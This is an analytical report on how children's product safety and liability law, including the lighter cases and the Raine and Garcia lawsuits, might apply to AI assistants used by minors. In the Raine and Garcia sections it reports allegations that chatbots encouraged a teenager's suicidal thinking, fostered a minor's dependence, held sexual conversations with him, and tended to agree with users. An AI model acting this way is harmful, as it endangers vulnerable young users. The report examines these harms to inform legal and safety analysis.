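# What children's product safety law implies for AI assistants that may be talking to minors

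## How minors come to use AI assistants, and how product safety law works

Product safety law holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for the dangers of the products they sell. Much of it concerns children, who chew, swallow and take apart whatever they can reach, including things not made for them. An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a conversational system open to the public that uses a computer model trained on vast amounts of text to reply to what users type or say. Minors, meaning anyone under 18, use assistants in large numbers, and the companies that offer them (the providers) often cannot tell which users are minors. Makers of medicines and cigarette lighters have faced a similar problem for decades, because some of what they sell to adults ends up in children's hands.

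Some AI assistants are general tools. Others, such as Character.AI, are companions, which providers design for continuing conversation, friendship and emotional support. *Talking to machines*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, distinguishes the two but notes that the distinction has become less clear, since both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation. A child can ask either kind for help with homework or talk to it about feeling lonely, so this report calls both "assistants".

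### Which minors use assistants, and for what

Providers' terms usually set a minimum age of 13. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people 13 and up, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025). Such terms allow a 15-year-old but not a 10-year-old, though many 10-year-olds use AI assistants anyway. The newest American figures come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The institute's parent, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies and campaigns on children's media use, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. It found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The share rises by about nine points per year of age, with no sign that children wait until they are 13. These single-year figures are rough. If the ages are evenly spread,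 each is based on about 135 children and could be off by about eight points either way.

Other recent surveys point the same way. Common Sense Media (2026) ran a separate American survey in March about all kinds of AI. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* gives the main results of a survey of teenagers by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), and Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online-safety education group, set out the details in *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). eSafety, the Australian regulator, summarised its own survey in *From homework to heartache*.

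| Country | Survey | When | Ages | Sample | Have used a chatbot or assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Youth AI Safety Institute | published October 2026 | 9–17 | 1,211 | 65%, in free time |
| US | Common Sense Media | March 2026 | 9–17 | 1,204 | 67% |
| US | Pew, via Scientific American | autumn 2025 | 13–17 | 1,458 | 64% |
| UK | Ofcom, via Children of the Digital Age | August–September 2026 | 8–17 | 2,004 | 81% of those online, in the past six months |
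| Australia | eSafety | February–March 2026 | 10–17 | 1,950 | 78% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. In the March survey, 58% of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, against "nearly half" in the October one, probably because the later survey covered free time and not classroom use. The age range behind the British figure is uncertain. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% for ages 11 to 17, which would make it less striking. Earlier in the year, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) had put AI use at only 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds and 66% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Either use jumped, the questions differed, or both.

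NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) also reports a higher figure. In research by the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. The students came from 21 schools and districts in the charity's own programme, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so the figure is weak evidence about the country as a whole. The March survey may instead understate use. Its polling firm reached children through their parents, according to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), and children who hide their chatbot use from their parents may also hide it in the survey.

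As to purposes, schoolwork and amusement lead nearly everywhere. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of American teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. More personal uses are common too, and they grow with age. Among the 1,032 AI users in the March survey by Common Sense Media, 57% had sought information or advice about their health or body: 42% of those aged 9 to 12, and 75% of those aged 16 and 17. Over the same span of ages, the share who had discussed feelings or personal problems rose from 29% to 48%. (These users include some who meet AI mainly in search results or image generators, so the percentages do not describe assistants alone.)

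Estimates of how many children treat an AI assistant as a confidant depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In Britain, 9% of child users told Ofcom that they used chatbots for company or for someone to talk to. In Australia, 54% told eSafety that they had used an assistant or companion for "personal or social reasons", a much broader category that includes life advice, health questions, talking about feelings and casual chat. As Children of the Digital Age points out, a child who asks for advice may not think of it as companionship. The same group imagines a pupil who finishes a maths problem and then asks the chatbot why a friend has stopped speaking to them. The product is the same for both questions, so a provider that wants to treat the second one differently has to recognise it as it arrives, and would like to know the pupil's age.

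### What a provider can know about the user

The easiest evidence of age to collect is self-declaration, in which users state their age at sign-up and nobody checks it. A ten-year-old can get past this by entering an earlier year of birth. eSafety examined four companion services and found that they relied primarily on self-declaration.

A provider can also look at the history of an account. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was building a system to estimate age from the way people use ChatGPT. The system would default to the under-18 version when in doubt, and OpenAI would ask for identification in some cases or countries. A phone's operating system or app store can also pass an app an age bracket, based for instance on a birth date that a parent entered when setting up the phone. Finally, the conversation itself can contain clues, such as mentions of a teacher, a bedtime or a driving test.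 But a child, the child's father and a trainee teacher may all ask for an explanation of fractions in the same words.

Providers have less of this evidence for the youngest users. People can use ChatGPT without signing up, and other AI tools are built into products that children already have, such as Google's search page, as Common Sense Media notes. Among AI users aged 16 and 17, 94% use it on their own device. Among those aged 9 to 12, only 64% do, while 47% use it on a school device and 37% on a shared family device. On a shared tablet, the account, its history and the age bracket may all belong to a parent, in which case the provider has fairly good evidence that the user is an adult even when a nine-year-old is typing.

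An assistant that does not know a user's age can try to find out, but this reduces privacy for adults too, since nobody can identify the minors without checking everyone. It can instead protect every user as if they were a child, which restricts adults and older teenagers more than they need. Altman describes a mixture of the two and acknowledges that the aims conflict. Under his company's rules, an adult may get help with a short story that depicts a suicide, but a user under 18 may not. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor loses that help, perhaps until they show identification, which Altman considers a worthwhile privacy compromise. The question of what a maker owes to people it cannot see is much older in product safety law.

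### The three parts of product safety law

Product safety law deals with a toy such as a stuffed bear with plastic eyes at three stages: before anyone buys it, after it has gone on sale, and after it has hurt someone.

A toy bear must meet safety requirements before it is sold, even if no child has ever choked on one. In the United States, a company that makes a product primarily for children of 12 or younger must have an accepted laboratory test it, and must then certify that it complies with the safety rules. For a bear meant for children under three, the laboratory pulls and twists the eyes. If one comes off and fits inside a small cylinder, roughly the size of a toddler's throat, the company may not sell the bear. In the European Union, the manufacturer must assess a toy's hazards before sale and put the CE mark on it to declare that it meets EU requirements.

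Regulators can have products recalled after sale. Suppose a toy bear passed its tests, but three parents then report that an eye came loose in the wash. An American company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, within 24 hours. Most recalls are voluntary, meaning that the company and the commission agree on a refund or a repair, but the commission can order a recall after a hearing. This system depends on reports, and a bad conversation with an AI assistant, unlike a loose eye, may leave nothing for a parent to find. Of the 823 chatbot users whom Common Sense Media surveyed, 17% said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of that group told a trusted adult about the most recent time, and 53% did not.

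Liability law applies after an injury, when the injured person or a parent sues for compensation. Johnson (2025), a lawyer who advises Common Sense Media, writes in *From Dolls to Downloads* that such claims usually take one of three forms. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the maker's own plan, as when a machine skips some stitches and one batch of teddy bears has loose eyes. A *design defect* is a flaw in the plan itself, as when the plan calls for glue and every bear sold has eyes that a toddler can bite off. *Failure to warn* means that the maker did not tell buyers about a danger they could not be expected to see, for example by leaving off a label saying that the bear is unsuitable for children under three. Toddlers cannot read labels and adults may lose the packaging, and American courts generally do not accept a label as a substitute for a safer design that was practical.

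What the injured family has to prove about the maker depends on the legal standard. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care, so the family must show that the company was careless, for example because it didn't test the glue or nobody read the parents' letters. Under *strict liability*, the maker pays if the bear was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the company had been. Johnson traces the reasoning to a 1940s American case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, in which a judge remarked that consumers no longer had the means or skill to check whether a product was sound. The maker can test the bear's eyes with a force gauge, which a parent in a toy shop can't realistically do, and it can spread the cost of the rare injury over the price of all the bears.

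Strict liability is simplest for a manufacturing defect, because the court can hold the bad bear up against the drawings. For a design defect there is no such yardstick, and the court has to decide what makes a whole plan unacceptable. Some American courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Many use the *risk-utility test*, which weighs the dangers of the design against its usefulness and the cost of a safer version. In a simplified form, the design is defective if

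(p − q) × L > c + u

where p is the chance that one bear causes the injury, q is the same chance under the safer alternative design, L is the size of the loss, c is the extra cost of the alternative for each bear, and u is whatever usefulness the change destroys. To put invented numbers on it, say that glued eyes choke one child for every million bears, that the loss comes to $10 million, and that embroidered eyes would remove the risk for 40 cents a bear. The change then prevents $10 of expected harm for each bear, at a cost of 40 cents, and the glued design fails the test. Juries seldom see figures so clean, and much of a real trial goes into arguing over whether the alternative would have worked.

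For the bear, u is close to zero, since hardly anyone likes a bear less because its eyes are embroidered. For an assistant, u may be large. If the safer version refuses to discuss suicide with anyone, it can't help a novelist with a chapter on the subject, answer a nurse's question, or talk with a bereaved adult. u includes what adults lose when everyone is protected as if they were a child, and much of the disagreement about assistants is over how large that loss is.

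### Binding law and analogy

Most of the rules for a toy bear do not apply to an AI assistant. Toy standards deal mainly with forces, sizes, flames and chemicals, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's statute defines consumer products as "articles", a word that fits a bear far better than a website. A bear with an assistant inside it is still a toy, so rules such as the one requiring its eyes to stay attached still apply. Liability law is less settled. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, treats products as mainly tangible things, but Johnson describes courts that have allowed claims over apps, and in one case a chatbot, to proceed. Mostly, these courts have not yet decided that the company must pay.

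Some laws bind AI assistants directly. Australia's online safety codes and standards cover certain chatbot and companion services, and require safeguards against exposing children to material such as pornography and content about self-harm or suicidal ideation. The codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026, and breaches carry a civil penalty of up to A$54.6 million, according to eSafety. The lessons of children's product safety law mostly carry no such penalty for assistant providers.

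The argument from teddy bears to AI assistants may still be a good one. The rule about a bear's eyes rests on the facts that toddlers put things in their mouths and cannot read labels, and that embroidered eyes are cheap. Extending that reasoning to an assistant requires similar facts about the 14-year-olds who use it, and about what other users would lose with a safer version.

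## Foreseeable misuse and the user the maker did not intend

Foreseeable misuse is use that a product's maker did not intend but could reasonably have expected. For example, the maker of a kitchen chair can expect people to stand on it to reach a high shelf. If the seat breaks under them, the maker can't defend itself simply by saying that the chair was meant for sitting. But sawing off the legs to use as tent pegs is unforeseeable misuse, and the maker is not responsible if someone is injured doing it.

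A danger the maker could have foreseen may or may not be obvious to the user. Standing on a chair is foreseeable, and the user can see that it is a little risky. If the chair's glue softens next to a radiator, the maker may know about it but the family will not.

Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement of Torts, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Comment m limits liability to uses that a seller can reasonably foresee, so sellers need not guard against every conceivable abuse. Under comment p, misuse can bear on whether the design was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, and how to divide responsibility. A court can therefore find that a customer misused a product and still make the manufacturer pay part of the damages.

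The term "foreseeable misuse" does not quite fit a child playing with a cigarette lighter. The child is using the lighter for its intended purpose, making a flame, but is not the intended user. In a series of lawsuits over disposable lighters, American courts disagreed about what a manufacturer owes to such a user.

### The lighter lawsuits

In October 1985 a three-year-old took a BIC lighter from Timothy Griggs's trouser pocket and set fire to the bed where his baby brother, Zachary, was sleeping. Zachary survived with serious injuries, and his parents sued. BIC accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that a child-resistant lighter would have been feasible and cheap, but argued that it had no duty to make one. Judge Caldwell, the federal trial judge in *Griggs v. BIC* (1992), agreed under Pennsylvania law.

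Caldwell rejected the parents' argument mainly because it had no limit. If manufacturers had to childproof whatever a child might foreseeably get hold of, the makers of matches, knives, stoves and scissors would have to pay when unsupervised children hurt themselves. He thought keeping such things out of reach was a job for parents, who knew the danger as well as BIC did. He listed about ten decisions in which other courts had found no duty to childproof lighters or similar products. Later that year, a federal appeals court upheld his ruling on strict liability but revived the parents' negligence claim.

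The Texas case began with a similar fire. In April 1995 five-year-old Daphne Hernandez took a lighter from her mother's purse, on the top shelf of a closet in her grandparents' house, and started a fire that severely burned her two-year-old brother, Ruben. Their grandmother had bought the lighter for her bar. She knew child-resistant lighters existed and had chosen not to buy them. Tokai, the manufacturer, sold both kinds.

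In *Hernandez v. Tokai Corporation* (1998), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was unsure of Texas law and referred a question to the state's supreme court. It asked whether a claim could go ahead if the lighter was intended only for adults and the risk of a child misusing it was obvious to the manufacturer and the buyers, but a safer design was available.

*Hernandez Ex Rel. Emeterio v. Tokai Corp* (Hecht, 1999) held that under Texas law a manufacturer could be liable when a child is harmed by a product meant for adults, though these facts alone would not win the claim. The court treated the product's adult purpose and obvious danger as factors in the risk-utility test, not as absolute bars to liability. An obvious danger weighs in the manufacturer's favour, sometimes decisively, because adults who see it can avoid it. When a product is sold for adult use, the court considers adults'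 convenience in judging its usefulness. The court also refused Tokai's request for a special exemption for simple tools such as hammers and knives. Most hammers pass the risk-utility test because their usefulness outweighs their danger, and a court can find this without defining a simple tool.

Ruben's family still had to prove that a child-resistant design would probably have prevented his burns or made them much less likely, that it was feasible when the manufacturer sold the lighter, and that it would not have made the lighter substantially less useful to adults. They also had to show that the lighter as designed was unreasonably dangerous overall. The factors against them included adults' tastes, even a mere preference for the older model, and any difficulty that adults with weak or stiff hands had with the safer one, which Tokai alleged and the family disputed. The factors in their favor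 were the chance that adults would let a child get hold of a lighter and the resulting harm. The evidence suggested that this happened rarely relative to the number of lighters sold, but that the results could be extreme.

Hecht also worried about demanding too much of manufacturers. A chemistry set for teenagers is not defective just because a younger brother might open it, and carpenters should not have to use nail guns designed to be safe for a beginner in a garage. Designing everything for the least capable user would "hold other users hostage to the lowest common denominator". In an earlier Texas case, a worker was hurt in a loader after his employer had removed its protective canopy. A fixed canopy would have been safer, but it would have kept the machine out of low spaces, so the court ruled for the manufacturer as a matter of law. A claim may therefore fail before reaching a jury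 if the proposed safety change would remove one of the product's main uses. The Texas court let the federal courts decide whether the claim over the lighter should go to a jury.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania took a different route in *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003). One night in 1993, two-year-old Jerome Campbell pulled his mother's purse off the top of the refrigerator, found a lighter with no child-resistant feature, and set fire to some linens. The fire killed him, his mother, and another of her children. A five-year-old brother survived.

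The strict liability claim failed because, under the lead opinion, a product had to be safe only for its intended user, and nobody argued that the maker intended the lighter for a two-year-old. The family wanted the court to ask instead whether the user was reasonably foreseeable. The lead opinion acknowledged the "visceral appeal" of this test but rejected it on the ground that strict liability concerns only the product, so what the manufacturer should have foreseen is a question for negligence.

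The negligence claim survived for the same reason. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided whether the manufacturer owed a duty of care by considering the manufacturer's relationship with the victims, the usefulness of its conduct, the size and foreseeability of the risk, the consequences of imposing a duty, and the public interest. The family's expert had cited federal estimates of 120 deaths and 750 injuries a year from children playing with butane lighters. There was evidence that a safety device would cost very little, and none that a lighter was more useful without it. A jury could therefore find the manufacturer negligent even though it was not strictly liable for the design.

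Three justices accepted this outcome under existing law but thought the separation was artificial. They reasoned that manufacturers choose their designs, so condemning a design also condemns the designer. Justice Saylor, who wrote for the three, quoted two scholars who compared the separation to a professor telling a student that a brief is awful while claiming not to judge the student's skill.

Pennsylvania law has since moved toward Saylor's view. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), the same court overruled the older decision that the lead opinion had relied on, and disapproved of its strict separation of negligence and strict liability. Plaintiffs can now prove a design defect either by what consumers expect or by weighing risk and utility. Because *Tincher* concerned gas piping rather than children, it left open how much of the intended-user rule survives, but the 2003 opinion is no longer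 a safe guide to Pennsylvania law on strict liability.

The evidence in these cases gives rough figures for the risk-utility test, (p − q) × L > c + u. The expert in the Pennsylvania case put the annual cost of these fires at $300 million to $375 million, or 60 to 75 cents per lighter, which implies sales of about 500 million lighters a year. According to the Fifth Circuit, the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated in 1992 that requiring child-resistant lighters would save $210 million to $290 million a year, deaths included, and would cost consumers about $95 million. At that sales volume, the benefit is 42 to 58 cents per lighter and the cost is 19 cents. The old design passes the test only if the child-resistant mechanism would also make each lighter at least 23 to 39 cents less useful to adults. The two sets of estimates are some years apart, so the result is approximate, but it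 helps explain why the commission banned the making and import of lighters without the mechanism from July 1994.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known lawsuit over a minor's use of an assistant raises the question of misuse. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, he at first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, as millions of other teenagers do. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that ChatGPT went on to encourage his suicidal thinking and that its design helped cause his death.

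The Raine family sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. The first version of *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* contains seven claims, some in strict liability and some in negligence. Pleading both is a sensible precaution after *Phillips*, and more so because, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out, courts have usually treated software as a service and not a product. If the strict liability claims fail on that ground, the negligence claims may survive. The family's lawyers say the company could have foreseen the death, which they call "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

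OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). According to the company, the full chat history shows that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also argued that, if anything could be called a cause, the causes included his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid users from bypassing the safeguards.

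Lawyers routinely plead every defence they may later need, so the list probably overstates what OpenAI will argue at trial. "Unintended use" is a weak defence because unintended use can still be foreseeable. "Unforeseeable use" would be a real defence, but California's standard jury instructions allow misuse as a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. That looks hard to show when a despairing teenager confides in a chatbot. The 100 referrals make it harder, since a company that trained its assistant to respond to suicidal users must have expected some. But the referrals also help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable care. And if a jury finds that Adam deliberately got round the safeguards, it might assign him part of the responsibility, even if OpenAI could have foreseen what he did.

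The intended-user rule does little to help OpenAI. At 16, Adam was over ChatGPT's minimum age, so his position is much closer to that of the adult with the lighter than to that of the toddler. Eight American states sued OpenAI separately in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states present the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app as part of a façade of safety. A 13+ rating does tell parents that the app is suitable for a 13-year-old, whereas lighter manufacturers never said that about their products.

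The *Raine* case is still in its early stages. In February 2026, the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped it with similar suits from several California counties so that one San Francisco court can handle the pretrial work. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits in July, and that the families' lawyers told the judge the number could reach 50 or more. On 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More suits followed in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The families were still fighting their cases on 1 December, when the San Francisco broadcaster KQED published *Families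 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. By then there was no reported ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective, and no reported trial date or settlement in *Raine*.

### From lighters to assistants

The lighter cases suggest an argument that applies to assistants in general:

1. Minors will foreseeably use the assistant.
2. The harm it may do them is grave.
3. A safer design is feasible.
4. Adults lose little by the safer design.
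5. An age limit in the terms of use does not discharge the provider's duty.

If all five are true, the provider should adopt the safer design. This is an argument by analogy, since no statute sets this rule for assistants. We can test it on two familiar products. It should not require a safer design for a kitchen knife, but it should for a lighter. The third and hardest test case is an assistant that its provider limits to adults, because the provider, like the lighter's maker, can say that it never wanted children as customers.

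Foreseeability is the easiest premise to establish, but it proves the least by itself. Every knife manufacturer knows that children live in houses with knives, and Caldwell was right that foreseeability alone would make manufacturers liable for every kitchen injury. Hecht accepted that makers need not childproof some ordinary household products, even though some children are certain to do harm with them. The surveys strengthen the premise by showing that young users and intimate conversations are both common enough for any provider to expect them.

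The provider of an adults-only assistant can object that the surveys describe products that admit teenagers. How many minors it should expect depends on how it checks age, and asking users to declare their own age won't stop many of them. A lighter manufacturer such as Tokai never learns who picks up a particular lighter, but an assistant runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can learn about its users from their conversations. If many of them mention their teachers and their homework, it can hardly claim that it didn't expect minors. The provider may answer that it doesn't read conversations, out of respect for privacy. That is a fair reply but a limited one, because software can count such mentions without a person reading anything, though adults may not welcome that either.

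The second premise is harder to defend than it sounds, because the formula depends on p − q, the difference the design makes to the chance of a death, and nobody has a good estimate of that for assistants. With lighters, the causal chain from child to flame to fire was short, and a federal agency could count the fires. Lawsuits don't provide a comparable rate for assistants. Some of the very many people who use ChatGPT are suicidal, and some of those would have died without it. OpenAI makes this objection about one person when it describes Adam Raine's earlier history. An assistant may also persuade some users to call a helpline, so a clumsy safeguard could cause some deaths as well as prevent others.

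The gap in the evidence does not show that the risk is small. Providers hold the conversations that researchers could use to estimate it, so they are partly responsible for filling that gap. A kitchen knife satisfies the second premise, since a child can do terrible harm with one, so a later step in the argument has to exclude it.

Lighters differ from kitchen knives in that a safer design was available. A knife too blunt to hurt a four-year-old would be too blunt to cut food, but the Fifth Circuit noted evidence of child-resistant lighter designs from as early as 1974, and Tokai, the manufacturer, held patents on several. The Raine family's lawyers similarly allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government. OpenAI also introduced parental controls after Adam Raine's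 death, which suggests that it could have built them earlier.

But a feasible safeguard may still not work. The Texas statute requires an alternative that would probably have prevented the injury or greatly reduced the risk of it. A child-resistant lighter relies on young children's hands being weak and clumsy, while an assistant has to work out, over weeks of conversation, what a person means when that person may be hiding it. If ChatGPT did direct Adam to help more than 100 times, then that safeguard operated repeatedly without preventing his death. His parents can reply that this is the best evidence that referrals were the wrong safeguard, and that a better design would have stopped the conversation or alerted someone. A court would need evidence about the effects of those measures, and the evidence about lighters was much better.

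Under the Texas statute, the safer design must have been feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control, which for a lighter is the day it ships. An AI assistant stays largely under its provider's control after release. The provider can change it overnight for every user, so it is harder for the provider to argue that an improvement came too late for the units already sold.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Adults gave up very little when lighters became slightly stiffer. How much they would give up with an assistant depends on which change the provider makes. Refusing to discuss suicide with anybody resembles the fixed canopy on the loader, because it removes whole uses, such as answering a nurse's question or helping with a novelist's chapter. Interrupting a user who has said several times that they intend to die would barely affect the nurse or the novelist,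 but an adult in despair may lose the conversation at the worst moment.

Suppose, for illustration, that the loss from a death is $10 million, as in the example of the toy bear, and that a safeguard costs the average user $1 a year in lost usefulness. The safeguard is worth having if it prevents at least one death a year for every 10 million users. If it costs the average user $50 a year, it has to prevent at least one for every 200,000. Nobody knows how many deaths a safeguard would prevent, so the case for one is strongest where adults would barely notice it. "Make the assistant safe for children" is too vague to test this way, so each safeguard needs its own assessment.

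Hecht's concern for consumer choice also applies here. Tokai sold two kinds of lighter and let adults choose, and a provider could offer both an adult version and a protected one. But Ruben Emeterio had no say in which lighter his grandmother bought. Offering both versions protects children only if they can't use the adult one, so the provider has to know who is using the assistant.

In Texas, a manufacturer's intention that only adults use its product does not shield it from liability, and Tokai's warnings to keep lighters away from children did not end the case. The older Pennsylvania rule is the main authority for the opposite view, but even there the negligence claim survived. An age limit in an AI assistant's terms of use is weaker than a warning printed on a lighter, because a child has no reason to read it and a parent may never see it.

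A provider's better reply is that parents are responsible for what their children do. One court quoted in Caldwell thought the risk from household tools "virtually nil when a child is properly supervised". This works well for knives, because a parent can see a knife in a child's hand, has known since childhood what it does, and can teach the child to use it. But a 14-year-old typing to an assistant looks like a child doing homework. Ruben's mother and grandmother both admitted that they knew lighters were dangerous for children, and this counted against their claim. Far fewer parents could have said the same about chatbots in early 2025. The reply will get stronger as the lawsuits make the danger better known, but parents still won't be able to see the conversation from across the room.

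For an adults-only assistant, the fifth premise depends on how the provider enforces its age limit. If users only have to state that they are 18, the limit amounts to a label, and the provider is in roughly the same position as Tokai. If the provider checks ages by a method that keeps most minors out, the check is closer to a child-resistant mechanism, and the provider can fairly claim to have adopted a safer design already. It could then leave the conversation as adults want it, and the burden on adults would be having to prove their age to get access.

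## Whether an assistant is a product, and whether it is a children's product

A family that sues a provider under strict liability must first show that the provider's assistant is a product rather than a service such as a haircut or a piano lesson. American law also has extra safety rules for a narrower category, children's products, which includes teddy bears. An assistant may not fit either category.

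### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app, which then carried a 12+ age rating, let him talk with chatbots modelled on *Game of Thrones* characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to it, withdrew from his family and his basketball team, and felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character.

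In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google go ahead. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim.

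Florida takes its strict liability rule from an older legal summary that doesn't define "product" but gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Conway therefore looked at how courts had treated things made of words or code. A mother who blamed a video game for her son's stabbing had lost because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. But a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver, since that claim was about how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

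Conway sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent material. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions within it.

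The negligence claim, which does not require the app to be a product, also survived. By releasing the app, Character Technologies had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control, even though it never had custody of Sewell as a hospital has of a patient. Google faced a claim as the maker of a component because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google had provided essential computing power.

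The defendants asked to appeal early, but Conway's court refused permission in July 2025, according to the National Law Review. The case settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in a student law journal. *The Warning Label*, from the newsletter scenarica, describes the settlement as part of a package across four states. No appeals court reviewed the order, and other judges are free to disagree with it. The student article also argues that Conway treated the app as a product without holding that it is one. Her wording is firmer than that, but she was ruling on allegations that nobody had yet had to prove.

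### Where design ends and expression begins

Conway's distinction predates chatbots. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much as he uses a compass. People use assistants both as books, when they ask for an explanation of mushroom biology, and as instruments, when they point a phone camera at a mushroom and ask whether to eat it.

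Some of Garcia's allegations clearly concern design. A missing age check, for example, can be described without quoting anything a character wrote. A missing filter for indecent material is harder to classify as design or content, because someone has to decide which sentences are indecent before the filter can work. An assistant's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes is even harder to classify, because the provider creates it through training but it appears only in the assistant's words.

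Conway connected the two sides by reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken literally, this would erase her own distinction, because everything an assistant says is possible only because of its design. A stricter approach is to ask whether the harm would remain if the words had been different. Suppose a 14-year-old stays up until three every morning talking to a character that keeps every conversation going. She loses sleep whether they discuss dragons or algebra, so her complaint is about design. But if an assistant tells her that a poisonous mushroom is safe, the harm comes from what it said.

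The Raine family's case against OpenAI includes complaints about both what ChatGPT said and how it was designed. The allegation that it encouraged Adam's suicidal thinking is about what it told him. A complaint that it should have ended the conversation or alerted someone is closer to design, though the safeguard would still have to react to what he and ChatGPT were writing.

### Later rulings

Courts have debated this distinction mostly in cases about social media. Johnson recounts that before *Garcia*, a federal court handling hundreds of young people's claims had examined features one by one, asking whether parental controls, filters and obstacles to closing an account each worked more like a physical article or more like ideas and free expression. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as extending this approach to a chatbot.

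A California state court took the opposite view in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the judge considered social media platforms services, partly because they are intangible and partly because everyone uses them differently. Applying product law would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". A jury still found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 on the negligence claim of the plaintiff, who was a minor when the harm occurred.

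In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content". That is close to the stricter approach. Garcia's claim about her son's final conversation might not have met it, but her claim that the app fostered dependence would have had a better chance.

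So a family can lose the argument about products and still win the case, but it then has to show that the company was careless. Another California judge, in *Neville v. Snap*, thought the choice between product and service was a "false dichotomy" for Snapchat and let the product claims continue. SCOCAblog agrees with the outcome, arguing that a company ships the same code to every user and that a hammer is a product whatever the customer builds with it.

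The comparison to a hammer fits an assistant less well, because customers use an assistant mostly for its changing output. In a suit over a man's suicide, Google argued that chatbots' dynamic outputs are unsuitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). But a design with variable output can still be examined. A slot machine gives a different result on each pull, and an inspector can still open it and check the odds. Researchers can likewise run a thousand test conversations and count how often an assistant encourages self-harm.

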